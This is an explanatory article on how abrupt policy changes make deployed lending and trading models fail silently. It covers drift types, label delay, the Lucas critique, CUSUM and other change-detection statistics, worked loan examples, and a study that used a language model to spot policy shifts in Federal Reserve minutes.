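# Detecting sudden policy-driven changes before deployed financial models fail silently

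## What a policy change does to a working model

A policy-driven regime shift is an abrupt, lasting change in how economic quantities relate to one another, caused by a decision of a central bank, government or regulator. For example, after a government ends relief payments, the chance that a borrower with a given income will repay a loan can change. Statistical models learn such relationships from past data, so after a regime shift, a model in daily use can keep producing numbers that look ordinary but are wrong.

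Lenders use models to estimate the chance that an applicant will fail to repay. Trading firms use them to forecast prices and place orders. Banks also use them to measure how much they could lose, often as value at risk, the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a stated share of days, usually 1%. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other US banking regulators, defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into estimates. The definition covers both decades-old regressions and neural networks. It excludes fixed rules that don't use such theories, and the regulators also left out generative and agentic AI as too new.

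According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 86% of the financial firms that answered a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority were using AI in the broad sense, compared with 75% in 2024, though the regulators warned that differences between the surveys limit the comparison. But much of the best-documented evidence on policy shocks still concerns conventional statistical models and rule-based algorithms.

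### How a policy decision differs from gradual drift

Most models lose accuracy slowly, as customers, products and habits change. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) distinguishes abrupt drift, where the data switch at once from one pattern to another, from two slower kinds. In gradual drift, the old and new patterns coexist while the new one becomes more common. In incremental drift, a single pattern changes continuously. A policy decision tends to cause abrupt drift because a rule starts or stops on a particular date.

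A policy change also affects many models at once. Models that share assumptions, data or methods can all go wrong at the same time, which the Federal Reserve and its fellow regulators call aggregate risk. The pandemic gave a rough idea of the scale, though policy was only one part of that shock. About 35% of banks reported worse machine-learning performance in the Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (2021). If two models learned from the same years, both may err in the same direction, so checking one against the other may not reveal the error.

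Policy changes often appear in text well before they appear in data, as happened when US student-loan relief ended. Interest on federal student loans began to accrue again in August 2023 and required payments resumed that September, but the Biden administration kept missed payments from hurting credit scores for another year (New York Fed, 2025). *Credit Score Impacts from Past Due Student Loan Payments* (New York Fed, 2025) then estimated that more than nine million borrowers would see significant drops in their scores once the missed payments reached credit reports. When they did, the recorded delinquency rate rose from below 1% to nearly 8% (New York Fed, *Student Loan Delinquencies Are Back, and Credit Scores Take a Tumble*, 2025).

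So well over a year passed between the return of required payments and the jump in recorded delinquencies. Anyone who read the announcements could have expected the jump, but a model that used only credit files had no way to predict it. Those files also still reflected the old policy, because the pause had raised borrowers' scores. The New York Fed's *Federal Student Loan Defaults Return After Pandemic Pause* (2026) found that just over 10% of student-loan balances were past due by early 2026, close to the level before the pandemic. On this measure at least, data from before the pandemic described the new conditions better than data from just before the jump.

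Some decisions come with no warning at all, as when the Swiss National Bank removed its cap on the franc in January 2015.

### Data drift, concept drift and silent failure

A model uses inputs *X*, such as an applicant's income and credit history, to predict an outcome *Y*, such as default. Data drift is a change in the distribution of the inputs, *P(X)*, such as more young applicants or higher incomes. Concept drift is a change in *P(Y | X)*, the chance of each outcome given the inputs, as when applicants with the same income and credit history start to default more often. Researchers also call data drift "virtual" or "covariate" drift, and concept drift "real" drift.

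Data drift can be harmless, because a model that has learned the right relation between inputs and outcomes may still give the right answer for an unusual mix of applicants. Concept drift means that the relation itself has changed, and a single policy change can cause both kinds of drift.

Predictions can be checked directly only against their outcomes, and the time between a prediction and its outcome is called label delay. For card fraud, the delay is days or weeks, until customers report charges they did not make; for loans, it is usually months. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls this interval the blind period and adds that regulated firms are also slow to deploy changes because they must first check new software by hand. Together, the two delays can stretch the time between suspecting a problem and confirming it to six months or longer.

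*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes monitoring measures by how current they can be. At time *t*, measures that use only inputs can run up to *t*, but accuracy measures must stop at *t* − τ, where τ is the label delay. With a six-month delay, today's accuracy figure describes how the model performed half a year ago.

During that gap, the model can fail silently, producing wrong outputs that look normal and set off no alarm. Many firms run drift monitors, which are statistical checks that raise an alarm when inputs, outputs or errors depart from their past pattern. A monitor that watches only inputs can miss concept drift, a change in how inputs relate to outcomes. Solozobov tested this on about 590,000 card transactions, artificially altering the data and withholding the outcomes for 30 to 180 days. The monitors caught data drift, and mixtures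 of data and concept drift, every time, but missed concept drift that left the inputs unchanged. Better tuning would not have helped, because nothing the monitors measured had changed.

### The Lucas critique

Why should a policy decision change the relation between inputs and outcomes at all? The classic answer is an argument about economic models from long before machine learning reached banks. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, took aim at the large systems of equations that economists were using to compare policies. He wrote them in the general form

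*y*ₜ₊₁ = *F*(*y*ₜ, *x*ₜ, θ, εₜ)

where *y* is the state of the economy, *x* stands for policy and other outside forces, ε is random noise, and θ is a set of numbers that economists estimate from past data. To compare two policies, they fed in two different paths for *x* and held θ fixed.

Lucas objected that θ is a summary of decisions. Households and firms choose what to spend, save and invest partly by guessing what comes next, including future policy. If the rule behind *x* changes, their best decisions change, and so does θ. He concluded that any change in policy will systematically alter the equations, because they consist of people's best decision rules.

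Lucas's example of household spending shows the mechanism. Suppose households spend a fixed fraction of the steady income they expect over the long run. Their past incomes fluctuated, and they responded cautiously to each change because it might not last. An equation fitted to past incomes and spending captures that caution. The government then announces a fixed, permanent annual payment. Households who believe the announcement raise their spending by the full amount at once, while the fitted equation predicts a gradual rise. From Lucas's formula, the equation's prediction *n* years after the first payment is a fraction 1 − β*w*ⁿ⁺¹ of the true effect, where β is the households' discount factor and *w* measures how much weight older incomes keep in the equation. With illustrative values of β = 0.95 and *w* = 0.6, the equation predicts 43% of the true effect in the first year and 66% in the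 second. The error fades in this case, but Lucas showed that it generally does not when the payment grows every year.

Temporary tax credits for investment gave a larger discrepancy. Firms bring purchases forward to catch a credit they expect to lapse, so a temporary credit moves investment more than a permanent one. The standard method treated every credit as permanent. Lucas calculated that a credit that is off for five years on average and then on for one would stimulate investment about 4.5 times as much as that method implied, though he thought a more realistic lag in investment would lower the figure somewhat. He argued similarly about the apparent trade-off between inflation and output. Producers supply more when prices rise faster than they expected. Once they expect the higher inflation, the extra output disappears, even though data from calmer years showed a stable relation.

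A policy change does not necessarily make every deployed model fail. Lucas himself wrote that his conclusion was "of only occasional significance" for short-term forecasting, which is most of what lending and trading models do. Forecasters of his day already coped with slow drift by shifting an equation up or down by the average of its recent errors. That repair works only when change is slow and outcomes arrive promptly, and neither condition holds for a lender facing an abrupt policy change. Lucas also rejected the hope that a model's parameters, θ, always move slowly. He noted that a tax surcharge everyone knows to be temporary immediately changes the relationship between spending and income, because people go on spending much as before out of a smaller income.

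He also argued that there is some hope of forecasting how people will respond to a policy change if it follows a rule they have discussed and understood, but very little if policy is a series of unannounced decisions.

Modelling change over time in more detail does not stop a policy change from undermining a model. The models that Lucas criticised were already dynamic, and he objected that policy could invalidate the evidence behind them (*Patterns, predictions, and actions*, a 2021 machine-learning textbook). Xu (2026), in *DSGE as a Structured World Model*, applies the critique to neural networks, using simulated economies in which households and firms plan ahead. Networks that also trained on simulated data from other policies and rare conditions made errors 10 to 280 times smaller under a new policy rule than networks trained only on data from the original rule. The gains were this large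 when the new rule pushed the economy into unfamiliar states, and smaller when it narrowed the range of states. Xu could generate the missing data because the true equations were known, but a bank cannot simulate its own customers this way.

### A worked example: 1,000 loans

A hypothetical lender makes 1,000 loans. Its model, which could be a simple regression or a neural network, gives half the borrowers a 2% chance of default and the other half a 10% chance. Then the government ends relief payments, and both groups' default rates double.

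| Group | Loans | Predicted rate | Expected defaults | Rate after relief ends | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower risk | 500 | 2% | 10 | 4% | 20 |
| Higher risk | 500 | 10% | 50 | 20% | 100 |
| All | 1,000 | 6% | 60 | 12% | 120 |

Lucas's reasoning explains part of what happened here, since borrowers with less money may change which bills they pay first. Another, simpler reason is that relief money had been covering some of the instalments, and the application form had no field for it.

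The applications look the same as before, so this is concept drift without data drift. Lenders commonly track a population stability index, which compares the current mix of applicants or scores with the mix in a reference period. Solozobov gives 0.2 as the usual threshold for a significant shift. Here the split is still half and half, so the index is zero, and the average prediction is still 6%. Some firms estimate a model's accuracy from its own predicted probabilities while they wait for outcomes, but that method assumes the probabilities are right, so it would still predict 60 defaults.

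Even some checks that use outcomes would pass. The higher-risk borrowers are still riskier than the lower-risk ones, so the model ranks people as well as before. A standard ranking score, the chance that a randomly chosen defaulter had a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen non-defaulter (counting ties as half), rises slightly from 0.68 to 0.69. But the model is no longer calibrated, meaning that its predicted probabilities no longer match observed frequencies. A lender that uses those probabilities to set interest rates or reserves now underestimates the risk by half.

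The gap between 60 predicted defaults and 120 actual ones is easy to see once all the outcomes are in. If the loans default independently, chance alone would typically move the total by only about 7 in either direction. But the lender has to wait for those outcomes. Suppose it makes 1,000 such loans every month and the first missed payments take six months to show up. By then it has made 6,000 loans using the wrong probabilities and should expect 360 more defaults than its model predicted.

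### Which signal, what fallback, whose authority

Readers can compare real episodes with this one and with each other by asking which signal showed the problem first, what the system fell back on, and who had the authority to act.

The lender sees the possible signals in a fixed order: the announcement that relief will end, then the first missed payments, then the defaults. The earliest signals are the hardest to quantify, since an announcement gives no figure for how far default rates will rise. Sadeghian and colleagues note that a monitor that watches error rates may not be able to distinguish a corrupted data feed from genuine concept drift. The difference matters because retraining on corrupted data damages a sound model, whereas after a policy change the model needs to be retrained on the new data.

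A fallback is the simpler or safer behaviour a system switches to when its main model is in doubt. Sadeghian and colleagues describe three responses to drift: retraining the model, alerting a person while the current model keeps running, and rolling back to an earlier version. The lender cannot usefully retrain for months, because it has no outcomes from the new conditions. Rolling back helps little if the earlier version learned from the same relief years. The lender could instead cut loan sizes or send more applications to human reviewers. It could also apply an overlay, an adjustment people make to a model's output because they think the model misses something. Doubling every predicted probability would repair the calibration perfectly here, but only because the example fixes the factor at two, whereas a real lender would have to guess it.

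The decision also has to be escalated, meaning passed from the automated system to a person with authority to change or stop it. The non-binding US guidance lists overlays, adjustment and redevelopment as possible responses when a model no longer performs as expected. It also calls for "effective challenge" from experts independent enough to criticise a model and with enough standing in the organisation to get it changed. If the alert goes to an analyst who can neither apply an overlay nor pause approvals, the lender keeps lending based on the old probabilities.

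## What statistical theory says about detecting a change

After each new number, such as a model's latest daily error, a drift monitor either raises an alarm or keeps waiting. Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms from ordinary noise, but a real change can then go undetected for a long time. *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024) treats this trade-off as the essence of the problem and describes a monitor built for speed as "trigger-happy".

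The theory applies to any model whose errors or inputs a firm can record, from a simple credit scorecard to a neural network. It does not depend on what caused a change.

### The CUSUM chart

In the 1920s and 1930s, factories began to monitor quality with charts designed by Walter Shewhart. A Shewhart chart raises an alarm when a single measurement falls too far from the average, usually by three standard deviations. It ignores earlier measurements, so a small but lasting shift can go unnoticed. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed adding the evidence up instead. His cumulative sum, or CUSUM, chart tracks

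*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *z*ₜ − *k*)

and raises an alarm when *S*ₜ exceeds a threshold *h*. Here *z*ₜ is the latest error, measured in standard deviations from its usual average. Subtracting *k* each time makes the sum tend to fall when nothing has changed. The floor at zero matters too, because without it a long quiet period would push the sum far below zero, and a later change would have to make up all that ground. A two-sided chart runs a second sum with −*z*ₜ, to catch falls as well as rises. Users normally set *k* to half the shift they want to catch, so *k* = 0.5 suits a shift of one standard deviation.

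The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* works through 15 random measurements whose average rises by about 1.3 standard deviations after the seventh. No measurement crosses Shewhart's three-standard-deviation limit. With *k* = 0.5 and an alarm threshold of *h* = 5, the CUSUM rises from 0.14 just before the change to 1.59, 2.99, 4.35, 4.98 and then 5.91, triggering the alarm on the fifth measurement after the change.

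The chapter also calculates the average time each chart takes to raise an alarm. The row below for a shift of 0.25 standard deviations comes from a guide by the software company JMP, *Using ARL (Average Run Length) to determine the performance of a control*.

| Shift, in standard deviations | Shewhart chart: average observations to alarm | CUSUM chart (*k* = 0.5, *h* = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
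| 0.25 | 281 | 139 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The CUSUM chart gives fewer false alarms than Shewhart's chart and still catches small shifts much sooner. Shewhart's chart is slightly quicker to catch very large shifts, so many users run both.

How long 10 observations take depends on how often outcomes arrive. Suppose a trading firm charts one forecast error a day, 250 days a year. It gets a false alarm about every 22 months on average and catches a shift of one standard deviation in about two weeks. A lender that charts one default rate a month, with each figure arriving a year late, would get a false alarm every 39 years on average. But it would take about 22 months to detect a real shift, because the first relevant figure takes 12 months to arrive and collecting enough evidence takes 10 more.

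The lender could tolerate a more sensitive chart. By a standard approximation, lowering *h* to 3 would give a false alarm about every five years and cut the chart's delay from 10 months to six, but the 12-month wait for outcomes would remain. For a big enough shift, that wait is the entire delay. If default rates doubled in the earlier example of 1,000 loans, the monthly total would move by about eight standard deviations, and the chart would raise an alarm as soon as the first month's figures arrived.

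False alarms also increase with the number of models. A single daily chart has roughly a 40% chance of at least one false alarm in a trading year, and a bank that runs one chart on each of 50 models should expect about 27 false alarms a year. Real errors probably trigger more false alarms than this, because volatile days tend to cluster and the calculations behind the table assume independent observations.

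### The shortest possible delay

Page designed his chart to be practical and did not prove that it was the best available. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, supplied the theory. Among all methods with the same average time between false alarms, he looked for the one with the shortest delay in the worst case, meaning the least favourable moment for the change and the least favourable data before it. When false alarms are rare, the shortest achievable delay is approximately

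delay ≈ ln(γ) / *D*

where γ is the average number of observations between false alarms. *D* is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the new distribution from the old, which measures how much evidence of the change each new observation carries on average. Lorden showed that CUSUM reaches this limit as false alarms become rare. George Moustakides later proved that it is exactly optimal by Lorden's criterion, as Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, recount.

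When normally distributed errors shift by δ standard deviations, *D* = δ²/2. A shift of one standard deviation gives *D* = 0.5, and with γ = 465 the formula gives a delay of about 12 observations, close to the 10 in the table. Halving the shift cuts *D* to a quarter, so the shortest delay becomes about four times as long. Veeravalli and Banerjee give an example with a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation, which is invisible on a plot. Their algorithm needs about 500 observations to detect it, or more than 40 years of monthly data.

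False alarms can be made much rarer with only a small increase in detection delay. If a control chart adds up log-likelihood ratios, an alarm threshold of *h* guarantees an average of at least e^*h* observations between false alarms, according to *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015). Raising *h* by one multiplies this guaranteed average by about 2.7 but delays detection of a one-standard-deviation shift by only about two observations.

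Lorden's result assumes that the observations are independent and that the statistician knows their distribution both before and after the change. After a policy change, nobody knows the new distribution. The formula is best read as a limit for ideal conditions, and a firm that has to guess what the change will look like should usually expect to take longer to detect it.

### The population stability index

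While they wait for outcomes, many lenders track the population stability index. To calculate it, a lender sorts applicants into score bands and compares each band's current share, *a*, with its share in the reference period, *e*:

PSI = Σ (*a* − *e*) ln(*a*/*e*)

Each term is zero when the two shares match and positive otherwise. The sum equals the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two sets of shares, added up in both directions. By custom, an index below 0.10 means little shift, 0.10 to 0.25 a moderate one, and above 0.25 a significant shift that requires action. (Solozobov's threshold of 0.2, mentioned earlier, is another convention.)

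In the 1,000-loan example both terms are (0.5 − 0.5) × ln(0.5/0.5) = 0, which is why the index missed the change.

It can also err the other way. Suppose that relief continues and the lender attracts safer customers, so that the lower-risk group grows from 50% of applicants to 75%. The index is now

0.25 × ln(0.75/0.5) − 0.25 × ln(0.25/0.5) ≈ 0.27

which calls for action. But the default rate within each group has not changed. The model predicts 40 defaults, and 40 is the right number to expect.

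Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, points out that lenders use the customary thresholds without reference to how often they produce false alarms or miss real changes. These error rates depend heavily on sample size. With *B* bands and samples of *n* and *m* applicants from the same unchanged population, chance alone gives an average index of about (*B* − 1)(1/*n* + 1/*m*). For ten bands and 100 applicants in each sample, that is 0.18, which counts as a "moderate" shift under the customary thresholds. With 10,000 in each, the average is 0.0018, so an index of 0.05 would be overwhelming evidence of a real change but would still fall below those thresholds.

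In *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, Potgieter, van Zyl and colleagues (2023) also conclude that fixed thresholds call for rebuilding a model too often in small samples and not often enough in large ones. They propose a statistic whose thresholds depend on the sample size and the number of bands. This corrects the false-alarm rate, but the statistic still compares only the mix of applicants, so it would not flag a problem in the 1,000-loan example either.

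### What inputs alone cannot reveal

A better index would not help if it still used only applications. If two groups' default rates double from 2% and 10% to 4% and 20% while the applicants stay the same, a monitor that uses only applications receives the same kind of data as it would have without the change, so it raises alarms equally often. A monitor with a 1% chance of a false alarm in a given month therefore has only a 1% chance of a correct alarm in a month after the change. More data or a more powerful algorithm would not improve this. Neither would watching the model's predictions, because the model computes them from the same inputs. In Lorden's formula, *D* is zero, so the shortest delay is infinite.

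Methods that estimate accuracy without outcomes therefore have to add an assumption. Three are common, and all of them fail in the 1,000-loan example:

- Some methods assume that the relation between inputs and outcomes is unchanged, and reweight old cases to match the new mix of applicants. The mix is the same as before, so they predict 60 defaults.
- Others take the model's own probabilities as correct, which again gives 60.
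- A third group assumes that defaulters as a group look the way they used to, as do non-defaulters, and that only the proportion of each has changed. These methods work out the proportion from the mix of applicants. An unchanged mix implies an unchanged default rate of 6%, so the answer is 60 again.

The true figure is 120. Each assumption can be reasonable in other circumstances. For example, the first suits a lender that has started advertising to a new age group. But the first two rule out concept drift, and the third allows only drift that would also show up in the inputs.

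A lender can do better by watching missed payments, but this assumes the link between missed payments and defaults still holds after the policy change. Researchers have also experimented with detecting policy changes from central-bank text.

Input monitors can still be useful when a policy decision causes both kinds of drift. For example, a sharp rise in interest rates changes both who applies for a loan and who can repay it. An alarm then gives the lender a reason to investigate, but it does not show whether the predictions have become wrong.

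### Tests that date past breaks

Economists have long tested whether a relationship changed at some point in the past, which they call a structural break. Gregory Chow published the classic test in 1960. The analyst picks a date, fits one equation to all the data, then fits separate equations to the periods before and after. The test statistic is

*F* = [(*R* − *R*₁ − *R*₂) / *m*] / [(*R*₁ + *R*₂) / (*n* − 2*m*)]

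where *R* is the sum of squared errors from the single equation, *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the sums from the two separate ones, *m* is the number of coefficients in each equation, and *n* is the number of observations. A large *F* means that two equations fit the data much better than one.

Chow's test needs a known date for the suspected change, which suits policy changes because their dates are usually public. But the date of the decision may be the wrong one to test, since people can react before a policy starts and its effects can take time to reach the data. For example, US student-loan payments resumed more than a year before missed payments appeared in credit files.

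Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron developed a method in 1998 for finding several breaks at unknown dates. It searches for the set of break dates that gives the smallest total squared error. Searching so many dates makes it easy to find an apparent break by chance, so the test requires stronger evidence than Chow's. Users also have to set a minimum length for each period, often 15% of the sample. With ten years of monthly data, that is 18 months, so the method cannot place a break in the most recent year and a half. This makes it a poor way to detect a change soon after it happens, though it works well for historical research.

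Rerunning a historical test every month to monitor a live model raises the chance of a false alarm with each run. If the test had a 5% false-alarm rate and the runs were independent, 12 runs would give at least one false alarm 46% of the time. Successive runs share most of their data, so the real figure is lower, but it still rises as the runs continue. Chia-Shang Chu, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White showed in 1996 that someone who keeps repeating a one-off test will eventually find a break even if none has occurred. They designed tests for live monitoring with thresholds that account for the repetition.

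### Conformal test martingales

Conformal test martingales, a newer family of live monitors, limit the chance of *ever* raising a false alarm. CUSUM controls only the average time between false alarms, and it is certain to raise one if it runs for long enough. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) explains conformal test martingales as a form of betting.

The monitor first gives each case a score for how strange it is, such as the size of the model's error. It then calculates a *p*-value, the share of scores, counting the new one, that are at least as large as the new one. If nothing has changed, the *p*-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A fictional gambler starts with wealth of 1 and bets that something has changed. Each new case multiplies the gambler's wealth by

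1 + ε(*p* − 0.5)

where ε is −1, 0 or 1, chosen before the case arrives. Choosing −1 is a bet on small *p*-values, meaning unusually large errors. If nothing has changed, *p* averages 0.5 and no bet makes money on average. By a result known as Ville's inequality, the chance that the gambler's wealth ever reaches *c* is then at most 1/*c*. An alarm set at 100 has at most a 1% chance of ever going off falsely, however long the monitor runs.

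Suppose that errors grow after a policy change and every *p*-value is now 0.1. A gambler who starts betting −1 at the change multiplies the wealth by 1.4 each time and reaches 100 after 14 cases. But the gambler did not know when the change would come. Someone who had also bet −1 through the 250 quiet days before the change would typically have only about 0.00001 left, and would need 48 cases to reach 100.

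With any constant bet, the delay grows in proportion to the length of the quiet period. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) addresses this by dividing the starting wealth among many gamblers, each of whom holds cash until a different start date. The gambler who starts just after the change has lost nothing before then, but began with only a small share of the wealth. Not knowing the date therefore reduces the logarithm of wealth by about ln(*t*₀) after *t*₀ quiet observations, plus smaller terms. For 1,000 quiet observations, the reduction is about 7, compared with 45 for the gambler who always bets −1. The paper also proves that a delay growing with ln(*t*₀) is unavoidable for any method that limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, even when both distributions are known in advance.

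In tests on simulated data and corrupted photographs, the new method caught shifts two to five times faster than earlier martingales when the shift came after 4,000 to 8,000 normal observations. It compares every new case with a fixed reference set. Some older versions keep adding new cases to the comparison pool, so after a change the pool gradually fills with the new pattern and the evidence weakens. But the new method monitors a score computed only from inputs, so a lender could not use it to detect pure concept drift.

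Prinster and colleagues also use outcomes. Their system runs one martingale on inputs alone and another on inputs and outcomes together. They illustrate it with simulated shifts in the data for a model that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, from a patient's age. When the patients become somewhat younger, the input martingale detects the change and the system adapts without raising an alarm, because the model already predicts well for young adults. When a new microbe makes sepsis more common in children, the martingale that includes outcomes raises an alarm but the input martingale does not, which suggests concept drift. A lender could use the same diagnosis to choose between reweighting its old data and rebuilding its model, but only after the outcomes arrive.

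The standard guarantee also assumes that if nothing has changed, the order of the data carries no information. A model's daily errors on market data often violate that assumption because calm and volatile days come in clusters. A martingale may then raise an alarm at ordinary volatility, and its 1% limit on false alarms no longer holds.

### Regime-switching models

James Hamilton's 1989 regime-switching model treats such clusters as part of the pattern. It assumes the economy moves between a few hidden states, such as calm and crisis, with fixed probabilities of switching. After each observation, the model updates the probability that the economy is in each state.

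Suppose the chance of moving from calm to crisis is 1% a day, and a crisis has a 95% chance of lasting another day. The model's estimated probability of crisis starts at zero. The returns on each of the next three days are ten times as likely in a crisis as in a calm market. The estimate rises to 9% after the first day, 52% after the second and 91% after the third. The low switching probability protects against false alarms because one bad day is not enough to make a crisis the likelier explanation.

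Analysts can use the model live, when it has only the data so far, or to date past regimes, when it also has later data. The historical estimate can therefore put the start of a crisis at the first bad day, when the live estimate of the probability of a crisis was still 9%. Published charts of past regimes often show the historical estimates, which make the model look faster at detecting changes than it would have been in live use.

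The model also needs examples of each regime. If a central bank does something with no precedent in the data, the model can only assign it to the most similar existing state. That may be enough to recognise unusual volatility, but the "crisis" state's forecasts are still based on earlier crises.

### When the next regime's arrival is uncertain

Machine-learning theorists try to bound the error that a model will make on new data. The usual bounds assume that new data resemble the training data. Poudel (2026), in *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift*, replaces that assumption with Hamilton's two states. If π is the share of crisis data in training and *q* is the share after deployment, then

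change in error = (*q* − π) × (error in crisis − error in calm)

For example, suppose a model is wrong 20% of the time in calm conditions and 50% of the time in a crisis, and 10% of its training data come from crises. If crises then make up 40% of the days after deployment, its error rate rises by 0.3 × 0.3, or nine percentage points. The error rate would not rise if crises were as common after deployment as in the training data, or if the model did equally well in both conditions.

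Poudel tested how well this works on ten stock indices from 2000 to 2025. Five kinds of model, from logistic regression to a small neural network, predicted whether each index would rise or fall the next day. The regimes were periods of high and low volatility, whatever their cause, so this is only indirect evidence about policy changes. In each test, Poudel trained the models on eight years of data and tested them on the following two. Poudel calculated a penalty from the difference in crisis share and how easily a classifier could distinguish the two regimes.

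When calculated from the actual crisis share in the two test years, the penalty had a rank correlation of 0.729 with the size of the change in error. Much of that correlation is built in, because Poudel calculated both quantities from the same change in crisis share. The version that a firm could have computed beforehand, using only the training years, is more informative. Its correlation was 0.084, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The classifier could separate calm from crisis almost perfectly, but that did not help to predict the crisis share in the test years.

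Poudel also proves a lower limit on the error of models trained only on calm data. Two different kinds of crisis can follow the same calm history, so calm data cannot reveal which one is coming. Any learner's worst-case extra error is at least proportional to the chance of a crisis multiplied by how different the crisis looks. More years of calm data do not reduce this minimum. A lender whose records all come from a period of relief payments faces much the same problem.

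### Forecasting after a break

If nobody can reliably predict a break, the choice of fallback matters more. In books and papers from the 1990s onwards, the econometricians Michael Clements and David Hendry examined the possible sources of error in economic forecasts. Random noise and badly estimated coefficients make forecasts less precise but do not usually push them in one direction for long. Clements and Hendry concluded that the main cause of persistent failure is a shift in the average level or trend of what the model forecasts.

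Many forecasting models have a built-in average and predict that the economy will return to it. If that average shifts, they keep predicting a return to the old one. A cruder forecast, such as "next month will be the same as this month", has no built-in average. It also misses the break, but its next forecast starts from the new data.

Suppose a monthly default rate has averaged 2%, and whenever it departs from the average, it closes half the gap each month. A policy change then raises the average to 6%. Without random noise, the rate climbs to 4%, 5%, 5.5% and 5.75% over the next four months. The table compares three one-month-ahead forecasts, with errors in brackets. The third is the old model's forecast plus that model's latest error.

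| Month after change | Actual rate | Old model | Same as last month | Old model plus its last error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00% | 2.00% (2.00) | 2.00% (2.00) | 2.00% (2.00) |
| 2 | 5.00% | 3.00% (2.00) | 4.00% (1.00) | 5.00% (0) |
| 3 | 5.50% | 3.50% (2.00) | 5.00% (0.50) | 5.50% (0) |
| 4 | 5.75% | 3.75% (2.00) | 5.50% (0.25) | 5.75% (0) |

The old model's forecasts are two points too low every month, because the model still assumes that the rate will fall back towards 2%. The forecasts do rise, which could reassure someone who looked only at them. The crude forecast's error halves each month. Adding the old model's last error to its next forecast is more accurate than the crude forecast in this example, and it is close to the repair that forecasters used in Lucas's day.

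Both fallbacks are less accurate than the old model when there is random noise but no break. In this example, the crude forecast's typical error is about 15% larger than the old model's. The corrected model's is about 41% larger, because each forecast includes the previous month's noise. Both fallbacks also overreact to one-off events. If a processing fault doubles the recorded defaults for a single month, the old model's forecast for the next month rises by half of the jump, while the crude forecast rises by all of it. A firm therefore has reason to keep its main model until it has some evidence of a lasting change, so it still faces the trade-off between delay and false alarms.

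Label delay also weakens the fallback. Suppose each month's default rate becomes known only in time for the forecast a year later. For the first 12 months after the policy change, the old model and the crude forecast both predict 2%, while the actual rate approaches 6%. In month 13, the first new figure becomes available and the crude forecast rises to 4%, then to 5% and 5.5%. The old model must now forecast 12 months beyond its latest figure, and over that period almost any departure from the average disappears from its forecast. It therefore keeps predicting about 2%, with an error of almost four points, until someone replaces the model.

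## Experiments on detecting and adapting to policy changes

A system that reads official documents might notice a policy-driven regime shift sooner than one that watches only prices or defaults. Researchers have tried this on the US Treasury market. Others have tested drift monitors on shifts with known dates, trained neural networks to adapt when a pattern changes, and added artificial extreme cases to lenders' training data. All these experiments used historical or simulated data, and none of the systems was making decisions at a bank.

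### Finding policy changes in Federal Reserve minutes

The Federal Open Market Committee sets US interest rates at eight scheduled meetings a year and later publishes minutes of each. In *Enhancing Regime Shift Detection Using Unstructured Data*, Yi, Mehra and colleagues (2026) gave the 120 sets of minutes from 2010 to 2024 to a language model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. They combined its output with statistical tests on 14 daily series, including Treasury yields, inflation, unemployment and the size of the Fed's balance sheet.

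The language model compares each set of minutes with the previous one and classifies the change in policy as major, incremental or absent. The researchers told it to expect at most one major change a year and to choose "incremental" when in doubt. It proposed 23 major changes. A likelihood-ratio test then checks each proposed date against the 14 series, using the 90 days before it and the 90 days after. The test works like Chow's test, but the equations have 315 coefficients and each period has only about 63 trading days, so separate equations for the two periods will fit better even if nothing has changed. To allow for this, the researchers generated 500 artificial datasets without a break and counted how often separate equations improved the fit by as much.

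The system also works in the other direction. A statistical detector proposes dates from the 14 series, and the language model reads the minutes on either side of each date. The model keeps the date if the minutes contain any policy news that could plausibly accompany a break. Yi and colleagues tried four detectors. Three (Bai-Perron, PELT and binary segmentation) divide the history into periods with different averages. The fourth, PCMCI, estimates which series help predict which others and proposes a break when those relationships change.

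The researchers scored every method against a list of 26 policy events, such as the first rate rise after the financial crisis, in December 2015. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 drafted the list, and the researchers checked each event against official records. A proposed date counted as correct if it fell within 90 days of an event, and each date could match only one event. Recall is the share of the 26 events that a method found, and precision is the share of its proposed dates that were correct. The F1 score combines them:

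F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The text-only method found 20 of the 26 events with 23 proposals, so its recall was 0.77, its precision 0.87 and its F1 0.82.

| Method | Events found (of 26) | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 20 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Binary segmentation only | 17 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Bai-Perron only | 16 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| PELT only | 15 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
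| PCMCI only | 9 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| Text and PCMCI | 23 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Text and PELT | 24 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| Text and Bai-Perron | 24 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Text and binary segmentation | 23 | 0.56 | 0.69 |

The data-only detectors' precision of 64% to 71% is hardly better than chance. The 26 events are so close together that a date picked at random from the 15 years has about a 63% chance of falling within 90 days of one, although the rule that each date can match only one event would lower a random method's score somewhat. The text result is much harder to attribute to chance. Of the language model's 23 proposals, 19 were the exact meeting at which an event occurred, whereas 23 meetings picked at random would include about five.

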